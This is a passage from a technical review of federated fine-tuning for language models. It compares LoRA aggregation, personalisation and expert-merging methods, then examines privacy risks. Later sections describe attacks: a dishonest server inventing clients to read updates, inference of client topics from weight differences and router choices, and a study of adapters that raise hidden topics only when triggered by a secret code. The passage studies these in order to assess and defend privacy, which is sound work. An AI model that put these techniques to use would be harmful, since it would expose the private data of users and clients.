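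There are infinitely many ways to write the same adapter. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FedRot-LoRA*, point out that for any rotation matrix $R$,

$$(BR)(R^{\top}A) = BA$$

so two clients can learn the same change to the model and still send the server factors that do not match. Their fix is for each client to rotate its factors before sending them, so that they line up as closely as possible with the shared factors from the previous round. The client aligns $A$ in odd rounds and $B$ in even rounds. Its product $BA$ stays the same, the best rotation has a closed formula, and the client sends no extra data. Early in training the shared factors are a poor guide, so the method can also apply only part of the rotation.

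Rotation reduces the error but does not remove it. It would not even fix the example with $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, because the method excludes reflections, and changing the sign of a single number is a reflection.

### Averaging the products exactly

The simplest exact method, FFA-LoRA, freezes $A$ and trains only $B$. Every client then has the same $A$, and averaging the $B$ factors gives the right answer:

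$$\Big(\sum_k p_k B_k\Big) A = \sum_k p_k B_k A$$

RoLoRA trains $B$ in one round and $A$ in the next, so it never trains the two factors together. FLoRA trains both and stacks all clients' adapters, which preserves every client's product $BA$ but makes the shared adapter as large as all the clients' adapters combined. With ten clients and adapters of rank 16, each client would have to download an adapter of rank 160. FlexLoRA averages the products, then uses a singular value decomposition to compress the result to the closest matrix of the original rank.

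Ma and colleagues' own method divides the adapter more finely. The product $BA$ is a sum over $r$ channels, each the product of one column of $B$ and one row of $A$. In each round, the server randomly chooses whether clients train the column or the row of each channel, and all clients follow the same pattern. Only one factor changes within any channel, so averaging is exact, and clients still train parts of both matrices in the same round. The method also halves what clients upload when the weight matrix is square.

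On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, CFLoRA averaged 79.7 per cent accuracy, against 76.7 for plain averaging of the factors. The experiment used RoBERTa, a pre-trained model with 125 million parameters, and ten of 25 clients with non-IID data took part in each round. But the other exact methods, RoLoRA and FLoRA, scored 75.5 and 76.0, no better than plain averaging. If the averaging error were the main problem, those two should have gained as well.

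CFLoRA's advantage more likely comes from how it trains the factors. It did best when it trained the column of $B$ 90 per cent of the time. At 100 per cent, which freezes $A$, accuracy fell to 75.3. At the 90 per cent setting, the method also multiplies $A$'s gradient by ten to make up for training it rarely, so some of the gain could come from that larger step.

### FedPA-LoRA at different degrees of heterogeneity

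Jeon, Her and colleagues (2026), in *FedPA-LoRA*, identify a second cost. If the server compresses the average product into new factors, clients start the next round from factors that look nothing like the ones they had been training. In their method, each client keeps its own $B_k$ and $A_k$ from round to round. The server averages the products, compresses the result and sends it out only as a reference $B_gA_g$, and each client minimises

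$$f_k(W_0 + B_kA_k) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|B_kA_k - B_gA_g\|^2$$

This is FedProx's penalty applied to the product instead of the separate factors. The researchers compared methods on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, with three clients and a larger RoBERTa model. They varied the Dirichlet parameter $\alpha$ from nearly identical clients (100) to very different ones (0.1):

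| Method | $\alpha=100$ | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging of factors | 87.3% | 85.9% | 86.9% | 85.8% |
| FFA-LoRA ($A$ frozen) | 86.7% | 85.6% | 85.6% | 82.4% |
| FlexLoRA (products, compressed) | 86.8% | 87.7% | 86.9% | 85.9% |
| FedRot-LoRA (rotated factors) | 87.4% | 86.8% | 86.8% | 85.7% |
| FedPA-LoRA | 88.0% | 91.4% | 90.6% | 89.2% |

Plain averaging's accuracy fell only 1.5 points from the most similar clients to the most different, so an exact method had little to recover. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the averaging error measured in one layer was smaller with rotation than with plain averaging, and smaller still with FlexLoRA, yet the three methods' accuracies were within 0.1 points of each other. FedRot-LoRA had a clear lead over plain averaging only at $\alpha = 1$ in this comparison, although Zhang and colleagues report that it consistently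 beats earlier methods.

FedPA-LoRA leads everywhere, by 0.6 to 3.7 points over the best of the other four methods. Its accuracy is higher with different clients than with nearly identical ones, though, which is a strange pattern for a better average. The likely reason is that FedPA-LoRA is partly a personal model. On these tests each client keeps its own classifier head, the final layer that turns the model's output into an answer. The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time at $\alpha = 0.5$:

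| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain averaging of factors | 86.9% |
| Product penalty only | 86.7% |
| Penalty and preserved factors, no personal head | 87.1% |
| Penalty and personal head, factors not preserved | 87.7% |
| All three | 90.6% |

Without the personal head, the method was 0.2 points better than plain averaging. The penalty alone did not help, which matches FedProx's results on other pre-trained models.

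Jeon and colleagues also ran tests without personal heads, using Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. On grade-school maths problems, FedPA-LoRA raised accuracy from 43.2 to 46.7 per cent, but the three clients had IID data, so the gain has nothing to do with themes. The closest test to a thematic split gave each of six clients code in a different programming language. FedPA-LoRA solved 41.2 per cent of the programming problems in HumanEval, compared with 40.2 for plain averaging and 38.7 for FlexLoRA. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the lead over plain averaging is less than two problems. All of them are in Python, so the score is weak evidence of how well the shared model served the other five clients.

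## Should clients with different themes share one model at all?

Clients with very different data usually do best when they share only part of a model. In *Unlocking Personalized Knowledge in Federated Large Language Model*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) gave each client a general, financial or medical dataset. The clients' own models averaged 30.29 on ROUGE-L, a model shared through FedAvg averaged 29.44, and FLEx, which shares some weights and keeps others on the client, averaged 30.91.

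FLEx gained only 0.62 points over local training. Similar methods gained more in some tests and almost nothing in others. Clients can share less than a whole model in several ways. Each can keep a private adapter on top of a shared model, or the server can train a separate model for each group of similar clients. A mixture of experts goes further by using a router to choose between specialised parts for each token.

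### A private adapter for each client

In the simplest arrangement, the server averages a base model $W$ as usual, and each client adds a small LoRA adapter that never leaves its machine. The clients together minimise

$$\sum_k p_k\, f_k(W + B_kA_k)$$

In *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*, Jiang and Sarkar (2026) combine shared parameters with private adapters to train models on which of two answers people prefer. They prove that disagreement between clients slows training of the shared parameters only to the extent that the adapters don't account for it, though the adapters add a bias of their own until they converge. In their experiments, gradients were consistently smaller than without private adapters, but training loss and accuracy were only competitive.

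Most methods for large models freeze the base and use adapters for both the shared and the private part. In *FedALT* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2025), each client keeps training its own adapter from round to round and never restarts from the server's average. It also receives a "rest-of-world" adapter, the average of all the other clients' adapters, and leaves that one frozen during local training. A small trainable gate $g_k(x)$, with a value between 0 and 1, mixes the two for each input:

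$$h = W_0x + g_k(x)\,B_kA_kx + \big(1-g_k(x)\big)\,\bar B_{-k}\bar A_{-k}x$$

Here $\bar B_{-k}$ and $\bar A_{-k}$ are the averaged factors of everyone except client $k$. Bian and colleagues tested the method with Llama 2 and eight clients, scoring each client's model on its own task with ROUGE-1:

| Tasks among the eight clients | Local | FedAvg | FedALT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.59 | 62.24 | 64.66 |
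| 6 | 66.67 | 64.53 | 70.48 |
| 8 | 62.86 | 62.19 | 67.55 |

FedAvg beat local training only when several clients had the same task. FedALT, which freezes the rest-of-world adapter during client training, beat both in every comparison. When clients trained that adapter too, the score with eight tasks fell from 67.55 to 65.75, even though they had more parameters to train.

The benefit of FedALT over local training varied widely between tasks. For working out whom a pronoun refers to, FedALT scored 83.04 and local training 74.62. For turning structured data into sentences, local training scored higher, at 55.14 against 53.12.

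A later comparison found much less benefit. Xiang and colleagues, whose twelve clients lost 4.9 points to FedAvg, also tested methods with private parts, giving local training the same number of training steps:

| Method | Accuracy on clients' own tasks | Gain over local |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 78.45% | – |
| FedDPA (shared and private adapters, fixed mix) | 78.72% | 0.27 |
| FedLEASE (one adapter per group of clients) | 79.00% | 0.55 |
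| FedALT | 79.06% | 0.61 |
| FLAME | 80.86% | 2.41 |

Local training's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.59 points across random seeds, so the first three gains could be noise. FLAME, Xiang and colleagues' method, gives each client its own adapter, a frozen average of the adapters from similar clients, and a frozen average adapter from each other group. A router mixes these adapters for each token. Clients download four times as much as with FedAvg, and the model takes 24 per cent longer to process an input.

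The advantage also shrank with a newer base model. FLAME beat FedAvg by 7.3 points with Llama 3.2 but by 1.4 with Qwen3, with which FedAvg already scored 85.8 per cent. Personalisation helps less when the base model already handles every client's task fairly well.

A client's "individual" adapter is not necessarily private. FedALT and FLAME clients upload theirs after every round so the server can compute the averages for everyone else. In *FedLAFP* (2026), clients upload only a compact shared adapter and keep a second, higher-capacity one to themselves.

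### Keeping one expert on the client

A mixture of experts replaces the feed-forward layer in each transformer block with several parallel versions, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, and only the highest-scoring few run. The model can therefore have many parameters but use only a fraction of them for each token.

FLEx starts from a pre-trained model of this kind. In each layer, the client finds the single expert whose output on the client's own text comes closest to the output of the whole layer. It copies that expert and adds the copy beside the original layer, with a gate:

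$$h = u + \sum_i g_i(u)\,F_i(u) + s_k(u)\,F_k(u)$$

The original experts $F_i$ and their routing weights $g_i$ stay frozen. The client trains the gate $s_k$ and an adapter on its copy $F_k$, and shares neither. It also trains an adapter on the attention layers and sends it to the server, which averages it with those from other clients. Sending only this adapter takes about a fiftieth of the traffic needed to send adapters for every expert.

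These are the ROUGE-L scores from the test with one dataset per client:

| Method | General | Finance | Medicine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 31.31 | 28.64 | 30.93 | 30.29 |
| FedAvg | 30.11 | 28.17 | 30.06 | 29.44 |
| FedAdagrad | 30.24 | 28.79 | 30.60 | 29.87 |
| FLEx | 31.54 | 29.89 | 31.31 | 30.91 |

Liu and colleagues tested seven methods that average one shared adapter, including FedProx, SCAFFOLD and several server optimisers. On average, none did as well as local training. FedAdagrad, a relative of FedAdam, was the best of the seven.

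The result was less clear when each of four clients had one type of task from Dolly-15K. Local training scored 41.88, FedAvg 41.17 and FLEx 43.13. FedAvg with server momentum scored 42.37, so one shared model beat local training. But that model lost the most general knowledge, scoring 40.13 on a separate test of science and mathematics, compared with 44.32 for local training and 49.74 for FLEx.

FLEx no longer had a clear lead once clients had mixed tasks. With ten clients and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, it scored 37.30, compared with 37.41 for server momentum. With a parameter of 1.0, it scored 37.54, compared with 37.51 for FedAvg.

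Matching the expert to the client's theme accounted for only about half a point of FLEx's two-point gain over FedAvg. When clients chose their expert using general web text instead of their own data, FLEx still scored 42.67 on the four-task split. The rest of the gain came from having a private expert to train.

Some of the gain over local training may come from extra capacity, since FLEx trains about twice as many parameters as an attention adapter alone. Liu and colleagues did not test a client that trained its private expert without sharing anything.

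### One model per group of similar clients

Clustering applies federated averaging only among similar clients. The server has to find these clients without reading their text, which it can do by comparing their adapters. In *Adaptive LoRA Experts Allocation and Selection for Federated Fine-Tuning* (2025), which introduced FedLEASE, clients first train alone for a short time. The server then groups them by the similarity of their $B$ matrices, and each group trains one shared adapter. Each client receives all the groups' adapters and decides how many to use, but trains only its own group's.

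Xiang and colleagues found that the entries of $B$ separated clients with the same task from clients with different tasks in every layer, while those of $A$ did not. All clients start with the same random $A$, and after a short period of training its entries still mostly reflect that start. $B$ starts at zero, so everything in it comes from the client's data. Grouping by $B$ recovered the correct number of tasks on all four of their benchmarks, which means that the server can also learn which clients have similar data.

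A mixture-of-experts model offers another signal, because its router already sorts text. *MoE Router-Guided Clustering for Heterogeneous Federated Instruction Tuning*, published in August 2026, presents a method called ClientMorpher. Each client runs some of its data through the frozen model and counts how often the router picks each expert. If $c_{ke}$ is the count for client $k$ and expert $e$, the client's profile is

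$$u_{ke} = \frac{c_{ke}}{\sum_{e'} c_{ke'}}$$

One version, ClientMorpher-C, groups clients whose profiles are close. The other, ClientMorpher-E, first groups experts that the same clients tend to use, then assigns each client to the group of experts that handles most of its tokens. Federated averaging then runs separately within each group of clients. The paper reports these average ROUGE-L scores on Dolly-15K:

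| Split | Local | FedAvg | ClientMorpher-C | ClientMorpher-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four clients, one task each | 0.482 | 0.493 | 0.473 | 0.499 |
| Eight clients, Dirichlet 0.1 | 0.439 | 0.496 | 0.496 | 0.493 |
| Eight clients, Dirichlet 1.0 | – | – | 0.491 | 0.494 |

The paper concludes that router-guided grouping consistently improves on FedAvg and local training, but these figures do not support that. With one task per client, ClientMorpher-C did worse than local training, and ClientMorpher-E beat FedAvg by only 0.006. Clustering can do little in this split because no two clients have the same task, so any group of two or more mixes tasks, and a group of one is just local training.

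At a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, FedAvg beat local training for all eight clients, and neither kind of grouping improved on FedAvg's average. The only client with mainly summarisation data gained from grouping, as its score rose from 0.355 to 0.385, but the information-extraction clients lost slightly on average. At a parameter of 1.0, there is no baseline to compare with.

FedAvg did better than local training by 0.010 on this single-task split but worse by 0.007 on Liu and colleagues' version, which used the same four Dolly categories. These differences are small and in opposite directions, so it is unclear which method is better on this kind of split.

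### FlexOlmo: separate experts and no rounds

All the methods so far average some weights between clients in every round. FlexOlmo has no rounds at all. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FLEXOLMO*, designed it for organisations that cannot pool their text but are willing to share weights trained on it:

1. A coordinator trains a language model on public text and gives every data owner a copy.
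2. Each owner turns the copy into a mixture of two experts, both starting from the public model's feed-forward layers. The owner freezes one expert and all the other layers, including attention, and trains only the second expert and its part of the router.
3. Each owner hands over the trained expert once. The coordinator places all the experts side by side in one model.

Owners can train their experts at different times without contacting each other. Each new expert learns to work alongside the same frozen public expert, which also makes the new experts more compatible with each other. In a test with four experts, the merged model scored 46.7 on average with this coordinated training and 38.8 without it.

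The router usually needs joint training on everyone's data, which would defeat the purpose. FlexOlmo instead gives each expert $i$ its own routing vector $r_i$. The vector starts as the average embedding of 1,000 of the owner's documents, and the owner trains it together with the expert. In the merged model, the vectors become the rows of one router. For a token with internal representation $x$, each expert's score is $r_i \cdot x$, and the layer's output is

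$$y = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }k} \text{softmax}(r\cdot x)_i\; M_i(x)$$

where $M_i$ is expert $i$. During training, each expert competes only with the public one, so it could claim tokens that suit some other owner's expert better. To prevent this, the researchers add a negative number to each new expert's score, which makes it handle a narrower set of tokens. Owners can also pick out public documents that resemble their own, and the coordinator can use these to adjust the router after merging.

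Shi and colleagues trained a public model with seven billion parameters on a trillion tokens. They used public text to simulate seven private corpora: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, maths and Reddit. They trained each expert on 50 billion tokens. The merged model has 37 billion parameters and uses about 20 billion of them for each token.

| Model | Maths | Code | News writing | Poems | Scientific papers |
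|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 8.2 | 1.1 | 76.0 | 47.8 | 48.1 |
| Expert on that theme, alone | 53.1 | 21.0 | 77.7 | 67.5 | 52.0 |
| Merged model | 48.5 | 17.2 | 80.7 | 62.2 | 54.3 |

The public model scored 42.4 on average across eleven groups of benchmarks, and the merged model scored 52.4. No single expert beat the public model on this average, because each did poorly outside its theme. But the maths, code and creative-writing experts did better than the merged model on their own themes. So an owner who needs only one theme may still prefer a separate model, as with the single-language clients of Sant and colleagues.

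The abstract reports a 41 per cent improvement over the public model, but a rise from 42.4 to 52.4 is about 24 per cent. Half of the rise comes from maths and code, where the public model was very weak.

A smaller test compared FlexOlmo with training on pooled data. It used the public expert and three others (maths, code and educational text):

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 |
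| Plain average of separately trained models | 39.6 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Pooled training, same computing power, half the data | 46.3 |
| Pooled training, twice the computing power, all the data | 51.5 |

FlexOlmo recovered about three quarters of the gain from pooling all the data. The plain average, which resembles FedAvg with a single, extremely long round, gained little. Shi and colleagues did not compare FlexOlmo with federated averaging over many rounds, so their results don't show that separate experts beat ordinary federated pre-training.

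An owner can also withdraw by having its expert and routing vector deleted, which removes every weight that its text trained. When the researchers deleted the news expert, the model became worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks changed little. The server can't remove one client's influence as cleanly from an averaged model, because later training rounds build on it.

### Smaller experts and fine-tuned experts

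Full-sized experts make the merged model large. *FlexMoRE* (Pirchert, Nielsen et al., 2026) compresses the published FlexOlmo experts without retraining them. It subtracts the public model's weights from each expert's and keeps a low-rank approximation of the difference, much like a LoRA adapter. This cut the model from 33.27 billion parameters to 10.75 billion and raised its benchmark score from 45.46 to 47.18. The gain is probably overstated, because the researchers picked each expert's rank using some of the same benchmarks. Compression did not hurt most experts, but it made the maths expert worse.

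FlexOlmo's method of freezing all the shared layers needs changes for fine-tuning. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) trained separate experts for maths, code, tool use and safety, and found that freezing these layers made the experts much worse. They suggest that fine-tuning has to change how the model behaves, including its attention patterns, while pre-training mostly adds knowledge. Their method unfreezes the shared layers in the last stage of training and then averages them across experts.

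The combined model scored 49.1. A single model retrained on all the new fine-tuning data scored 47.8, or 50.5 when more of the original training was also repeated. Adding experts later did little harm to earlier ones, and the maths score fell only from 57.9 to 56.2 as experts for code, tool use and safety were added. However, the general chat score dropped from 48.9 before any expert was added to 38.7 with all four.

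These changes weaken the case for using the method with private data. The router needs a sample of about 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data from every domain, so somebody has to see part of each owner's text. Averaging the shared layers also means that deleting an expert no longer removes everything the model learned from its owner's data.

### How much training text leaks from an expert?

Giving each data owner a separate expert may concentrate what the model memorises from that owner's text in that expert. In FlexOlmo, each owner's data trains only one expert, and anyone who has the merged model's weights can separate that expert from the rest.

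Shi and colleagues tested for this with 10,000 documents from the maths corpus. For each document, they gave the model the first 32 tokens and had it write the next 256, ten times. They counted a document as extracted if any attempt was at least 90 per cent similar to the original, measured by the number of edits needed to turn one into the other.

| Model | Documents extracted |
|---|---|
| Public model, never trained on the maths corpus | 0.1% |
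| FlexOlmo with the maths expert | 0.7% |
| Maths expert alone | 1.6% |
| Check: a model trained 100 times over on a small dataset | 60% |

The 0.1 per cent is a control rate, needed because even a model that has never seen a document occasionally reproduces it when the opening allows only one sensible continuation. Extraction from the maths expert alone was sixteen times as frequent as in the control, and extraction from the merged model was seven times as frequent. It is safer for an owner to plan around the higher figure, since an attacker with the weights can use the maths expert alone.

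Shi and colleagues expect these rates to be an upper bound for their corpora, because the maths corpus was the smallest and its expert trained on it three times. But their table of data sizes lists 20.3 billion tokens of maths and only 9.9 billion of Reddit posts, so 50 billion tokens of training would cover the Reddit corpus about five times. They did not test the Reddit expert, which may leak more.

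The test also counts only long, nearly exact copies, so a model that revealed only a name or a phone number would pass. The experiments did not include a model trained with federated averaging on the same corpora, so it is unclear how much of the leakage comes from keeping one owner's text in one expert.

Shi and colleagues consider FlexOlmo suitable as it is for owners who can accept a small amount of leakage. For private or sensitive data, they recommend training the expert with differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one record can affect the result. Each owner can decide separately whether to do this. They did not measure how much it would reduce quality.

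### Which clients can afford to specialise?

Specialisation requires enough text on a theme. The smallest FlexOlmo corpus has 9.9 billion tokens. The average client in Fed-WildChat, the benchmark of ChatGPT conversations, has 527 samples. Even at 1,000 tokens per sample, that client has about 19,000 times less text than the smallest FlexOlmo corpus, far too little to train an expert the way FlexOlmo does.

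A private adapter needs much less data. In Xiang and colleagues' experiments, each client had 600 examples, and the clients' own adapters still beat FedAvg. But their tasks were narrow, with a few fixed answers, and such tasks are easier to learn from little data than open conversation. Bian and colleagues also tested clients with less data, using a smaller model, Bloom. FedALT's average fell from 48.09 with eight clients to 47.34 with sixteen clients that each had about half as much data, and to 44.07 with 24 clients. It still beat the other methods with every number of clients.

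Sharing part of a model can protect clients with little data from overfitting. In *On-Device Collaborative Language Modeling via a Mixture of Generalists and Specialists* (Fan, Messmer and colleagues, 2025), users share "generalist" experts and keep "specialist" experts on their own devices, with as many specialists as each device has room for. A router chooses between the experts for each token. The generalists, which all users train, limited how far a model could overfit one user's text.

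The model also has to recognise the theme of each question. Shi and colleagues had a language model label each question and send it to a single expert, which scored 40.0 or 40.8 depending on the labelling model. FlexOlmo's router scored 46.7 without its final adjustment. The router can combine several experts on the same question, so a wrong choice does less damage. Choosing experts for each question also suits a person who asks about several subjects better than a single label for the whole client would.

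## What does keeping conversations on the client protect, and from whom?

Keeping conversations on the client protects them from anyone who would otherwise get hold of a central copy, such as a hacker, a court or a company that buys the service. It protects them much less from the server. In every round the server receives updates from clients that each trained only on their own text, and such an update can reveal what a client talks about even if nobody recovers a sentence from it.

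### What each party sees

Plain federated training adds no protection beyond leaving the text where it is. Each party then has access to the following:

| Party | What it can see |
|---|---|
| Server | Each client's update, usually the number of examples behind it, and every version of the shared model |
| Other clients | The shared model in each round they join |
| Users of the finished model | The model's answers, or its weights if the operator publishes them |
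| Thief who breaks into one client | That client's raw text |
| Thief who breaks into the server | The shared model and any updates the server has stored |
| Court, or buyer of the operator | Whatever the operator has stored |

The server's operator can see which client sent each update, and can add the update to the shared model to get the model that client trained. When the clients are phones, this is a language model fine-tuned on one person's chats. The operator may also be able to reconstruct some of the text, which is the subject of the next section.

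Other clients see only the combined result, but in a small federation they can work backwards from it. In *GuidaPA*, the chatbot project with two government offices, each office knows its own model and the average. In the earlier example, one parameter ended at 1.10 on the radio client, and the weighted average was 1.0123. If the radio office knows the weights, it can calculate the telecoms office's value:

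$$\frac{1.0123 - 0.4156 \times 1.10}{0.5844} = 0.95$$

With 100 clients taking part, the same subtraction gives only the average of the other 99.

Some personalised methods reveal more about a client to other clients than FedAvg does. FedLEASE sends every group's adapter to every client, so when a group has only one member, every client receives that member's adapter. Users of the finished model see the least, though they may still be able to extract some training text from it.

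Keeping conversations on the client mainly protects against large-scale theft. *Federated Learning* (2025), by the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), notes that without central storage a single breach is very unlikely to affect all the training data. But phone owners generally lack the expertise and resources that an organisation can put into security, so an individual client may be easier to break into than a well-run data centre.

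A court can't make the operator hand over chats that the operator never had, but it can still order a client, such as a hospital, to produce its own records. Joining a federation therefore gives the hospital little protection from court orders.

### The sale of Character.AI

A company that stores users' conversations centrally may try to sell them if it goes bankrupt. Character.AI, a service on which people talk to AI characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its assets up for sale. These included its AI models, training datasets and users' private conversations (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*). State attorneys general say the data covers the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child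 Data*).

Character.AI announced the winning bids in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A newly formed company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, bid over $32 million for the platform and its models. User information would transfer with the platform, except for the accounts and data of users under 18. Character.AI says this is not a sale to a data buyer, because the new owner will keep the service running and users will need their chat histories. The bankruptcy court still has to approve the sale and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

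Users had little control over what happened to their data. Jones recounts that during a test by two consumer groups, a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia asked for nine conditions on how the sale would treat user data. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the draft sale contract contained none of them in early November.

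Federated training removes only the copy of conversations that the operator would have made for training. If Character.AI had trained its models on users' devices, it would not have needed a training dataset of chats, so it would have had none to sell. It would still have had the models, along with whatever they had memorised. It would probably also have had the chat histories, because a service that answers from its own servers receives every message and usually saves it so that users can return to the conversation. Avoiding a central store altogether requires running the assistant on the client's device or deleting each conversation after answering.

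The companies behind the main chat assistants collect conversations on their own servers. In 2025, OpenAI trained on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless they opted out, and Anthropic introduced a similar setting for Claude. Neither had announced federated training on these conversations. Federated training on personal devices exists for speech recognition and predictive text, which AEPD gives as examples. Those models are small enough to run and train on a phone.

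### How secure aggregation hides individual updates

The server needs only the sum of the clients' updates to compute the new shared model. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that gives the server only that sum. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the server adds up the updates.

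Suppose clients A, B and C have updates of 4, 7 and 1 for one parameter. A and B share the mask 50, A and C share 20, and B and C share 35. All arithmetic is modulo 100, so 100 becomes 0 and −8 becomes 92.

| Client | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +50, +20 | 74 |
| B | 7 | −50, +35 | 92 |
| C | 1 | −20, −35 | 46 |
| Sum | 12 | 0 | 212, which becomes 12 |

Each mask is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so each masked number is too. The server learns nothing from A's 74 about whether A's update was 4 or 90, but it still gets the exact sum.

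Real clients round their updates to whole numbers, then do this for every parameter with a much larger modulus. For a weighted average, each client multiplies its update by its number of examples before masking it, and also sends that number, masked the same way. The server then divides the sum of the weighted updates by the total number of examples.

Phones often lose their connection, which leaves masks that don't cancel. If C drops out before sending anything, the server adds 74 and 92 and gets 66 instead of 11, because the masks that A and B share with C are still in the total. In a widely used protocol that Google researchers published in 2017, clients give each other pieces of their secret keys in advance, so that the remaining clients, if there are enough of them, can together remove the leftover masks. Each client also adds a second mask of its own. Without this second mask, the server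 could receive C's masked update, falsely report that C had dropped out, and use the recovered masks to read the update.

### What the sum still gives away

Secure aggregation protects clients less when fewer of them are in the sum. If clients A, B and C send updates that total 12, and A sent 4, A can work out that B and C sent 8 between them. With only two clients, like the two offices in *GuidaPA*, each could recover the other's update exactly. Protection would also be weak in the multi-turn runs of FedLLM-Bench, where the server drew only three clients per round.

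The server also sees many sums, each over a different set of clients. Suppose a test on each sum can count the participants who write about cancer. If the count is 1 when A and B take part, 1 when A and C take part and 0 when B and C take part, then A is the person writing about cancer. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) studies this kind of attack, which infers a property of one client even though the individual updates are hidden. Thematic clients are probably easier targets, because they send a similar signal every time they take part.

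A dishonest server can invent clients. If it controls B and C, it knows their updates and masks and can read A's update. It can also send out a model altered to make the updates reveal text. *Decepticons* (2022) showed that this works even when the server sees only updates averaged over several users. Secure aggregation therefore protects best against a server that follows the protocol but tries to infer clients' data from what it receives. It doesn't reduce what the finished model can reveal, because the model is the same with or without masks.

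### Reading a client's subjects from its update

Without secure aggregation, the server has copies of the model from before and after it trained on a single client's text. Researchers who audit fine-tuned models also work with before and after copies, usually to find out whether a model has learned something its developer has not disclosed. Their studies did not involve federated training, but their methods need little beyond what the server already has.

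The simplest of these methods compares the two models' outputs. In Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), *Diff Mining*, the researchers run both models on ordinary web text and calculate, for each possible next token $v$ after a context $x$,

$$d_v(x) = \ell'_v(x) - \ell_v(x)$$

where $\ell_v$ is the original model's score for the token and $\ell'_v$ is the fine-tuned model's. At each position they list the tokens whose scores rose most, and then they count which tokens appear on these lists most often. A model that has trained on cake recipes tends to raise the score of "cake" even in text about something else.

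Training a model on two subjects did not hide either one. One test model had learned false facts about both cake baking and comments in computer code. Grouping tokens whose scores tended to rise together produced separate groups for baking and for code. A third group consisted almost entirely of words in capitals, which came from headings in the training documents, so the method can also reveal how a client's text is formatted. The method still found relevant words when the training data contained twice as much unrelated text as text on the theme.

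Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained a LoRA adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own training. They made 4,760 small adapters, each of which made the model bring up a different topic, but only when a message began with a secret code. They used 4,660 of these to train the describing adapter and tested it on the other 100. When asked "What topic were you trained on?", the fine-tuned models scored 4.76 out of 5 with the describing adapter and 1.21 without it.

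The method did not transfer well, and an adapter that had learned to name hidden topics was useless for summarising news stories. This limitation may matter less to a server, because it chooses the model that all clients train. It could simulate thousands of clients with known themes on that model and use them to learn how to identify the themes of real clients.

A server could also learn roughly what a client's chats are about by searching for public documents that resemble them. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared original and fine-tuned weights to select matching text from a large public collection. They then trained a model on the selected text in place of the real data. On a news classification task, it reached 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 65 per cent for randomly chosen text and 88 per cent for the expert benchmark.

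All three studies used models that had finished fine-tuning, often on one clearly defined subject. A client in FedLLM-Bench takes only ten small steps per round, so one update carries a much weaker signal. A server can combine the updates a client sends over many rounds, but these methods have not been tested on real chats.

*Whispers of Data* (2025) provides more direct evidence from federated classifiers. Its attack infers what share of a client's examples belongs to each label. The attacker simulates clients with known label mixes, tracks how well their models do on each label during training, and trains an attack model to infer the mix from that record. If the labels are themes, the attack reveals the client's interests.

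The subject of a client's conversations is probably easier to infer from its update than any individual text, because every message on that subject pushes the update in a similar direction. Membership inference, which means deciding whether a particular text was in the training data, is much harder. The survey *Federated Large Language Models* (2025) describes a large test on language models of up to 12 billion parameters, in which such attacks mostly did only slightly better than guessing.

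### Router choices

In a mixture-of-experts model, the router's choices can reveal much of the text, not only its subject. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a model to reconstruct text from the list of experts that handled each token. It recovered 91.2 per cent of tokens in 32-token passages. Adding noise reduced recovery but did not prevent it, and Nuriyev and Kulp recommend treating expert choices as no less sensitive than the text.

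The router profiles that ClientMorpher uses to group clients are much less exposed to that attack because they omit token order. They still reveal each client's subjects, since that is their purpose. A server could run medical, legal and financial text through the same frozen model, see which experts handle each, and compare the results with a client's profile.

Usage counts may also help attackers with membership inference, working out whether a given text was in a model's fine-tuning data. *When Routing Reveals Membership* (2026) studies attacks that use routing signals ranging from detailed scores to overall counts of expert use.

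### Why grouping clients conflicts with hiding their updates

Clustering methods such as FedLEASE and ClientMorpher group clients by comparing what each one sends. If secure aggregation hides the individual contributions, the server cannot make this comparison.

Group membership also reveals information about a client. The server can find out what a group has in common if it already knows the subjects of just one member. It could even create that member, for example by training an adapter on text about debt and seeing which clients end up in the same group.

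Clients could instead choose their own group. Each would download every group's model and pick the one that best predicts its own text. It would then send a masked update for every group, with zeros for all groups except its own. The masks hide which updates are zero, and the server still gets the correct sum for each group. But with eight groups, each client uploads eight times as much. If a group has only one member, the sum is that client's update, though the server could not identify the client.

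Grouping clients by theme also weakens the protection that summing their updates normally provides, and more precise grouping weakens it further. In a sum over ten random clients, one person's questions about an illness make up a tenth of the signal, and the server can't tell which of the ten asked them. If the ten were grouped because they all write about that illness, the sum reveals the subject for every one of them.

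### Do updates and models count as personal data?

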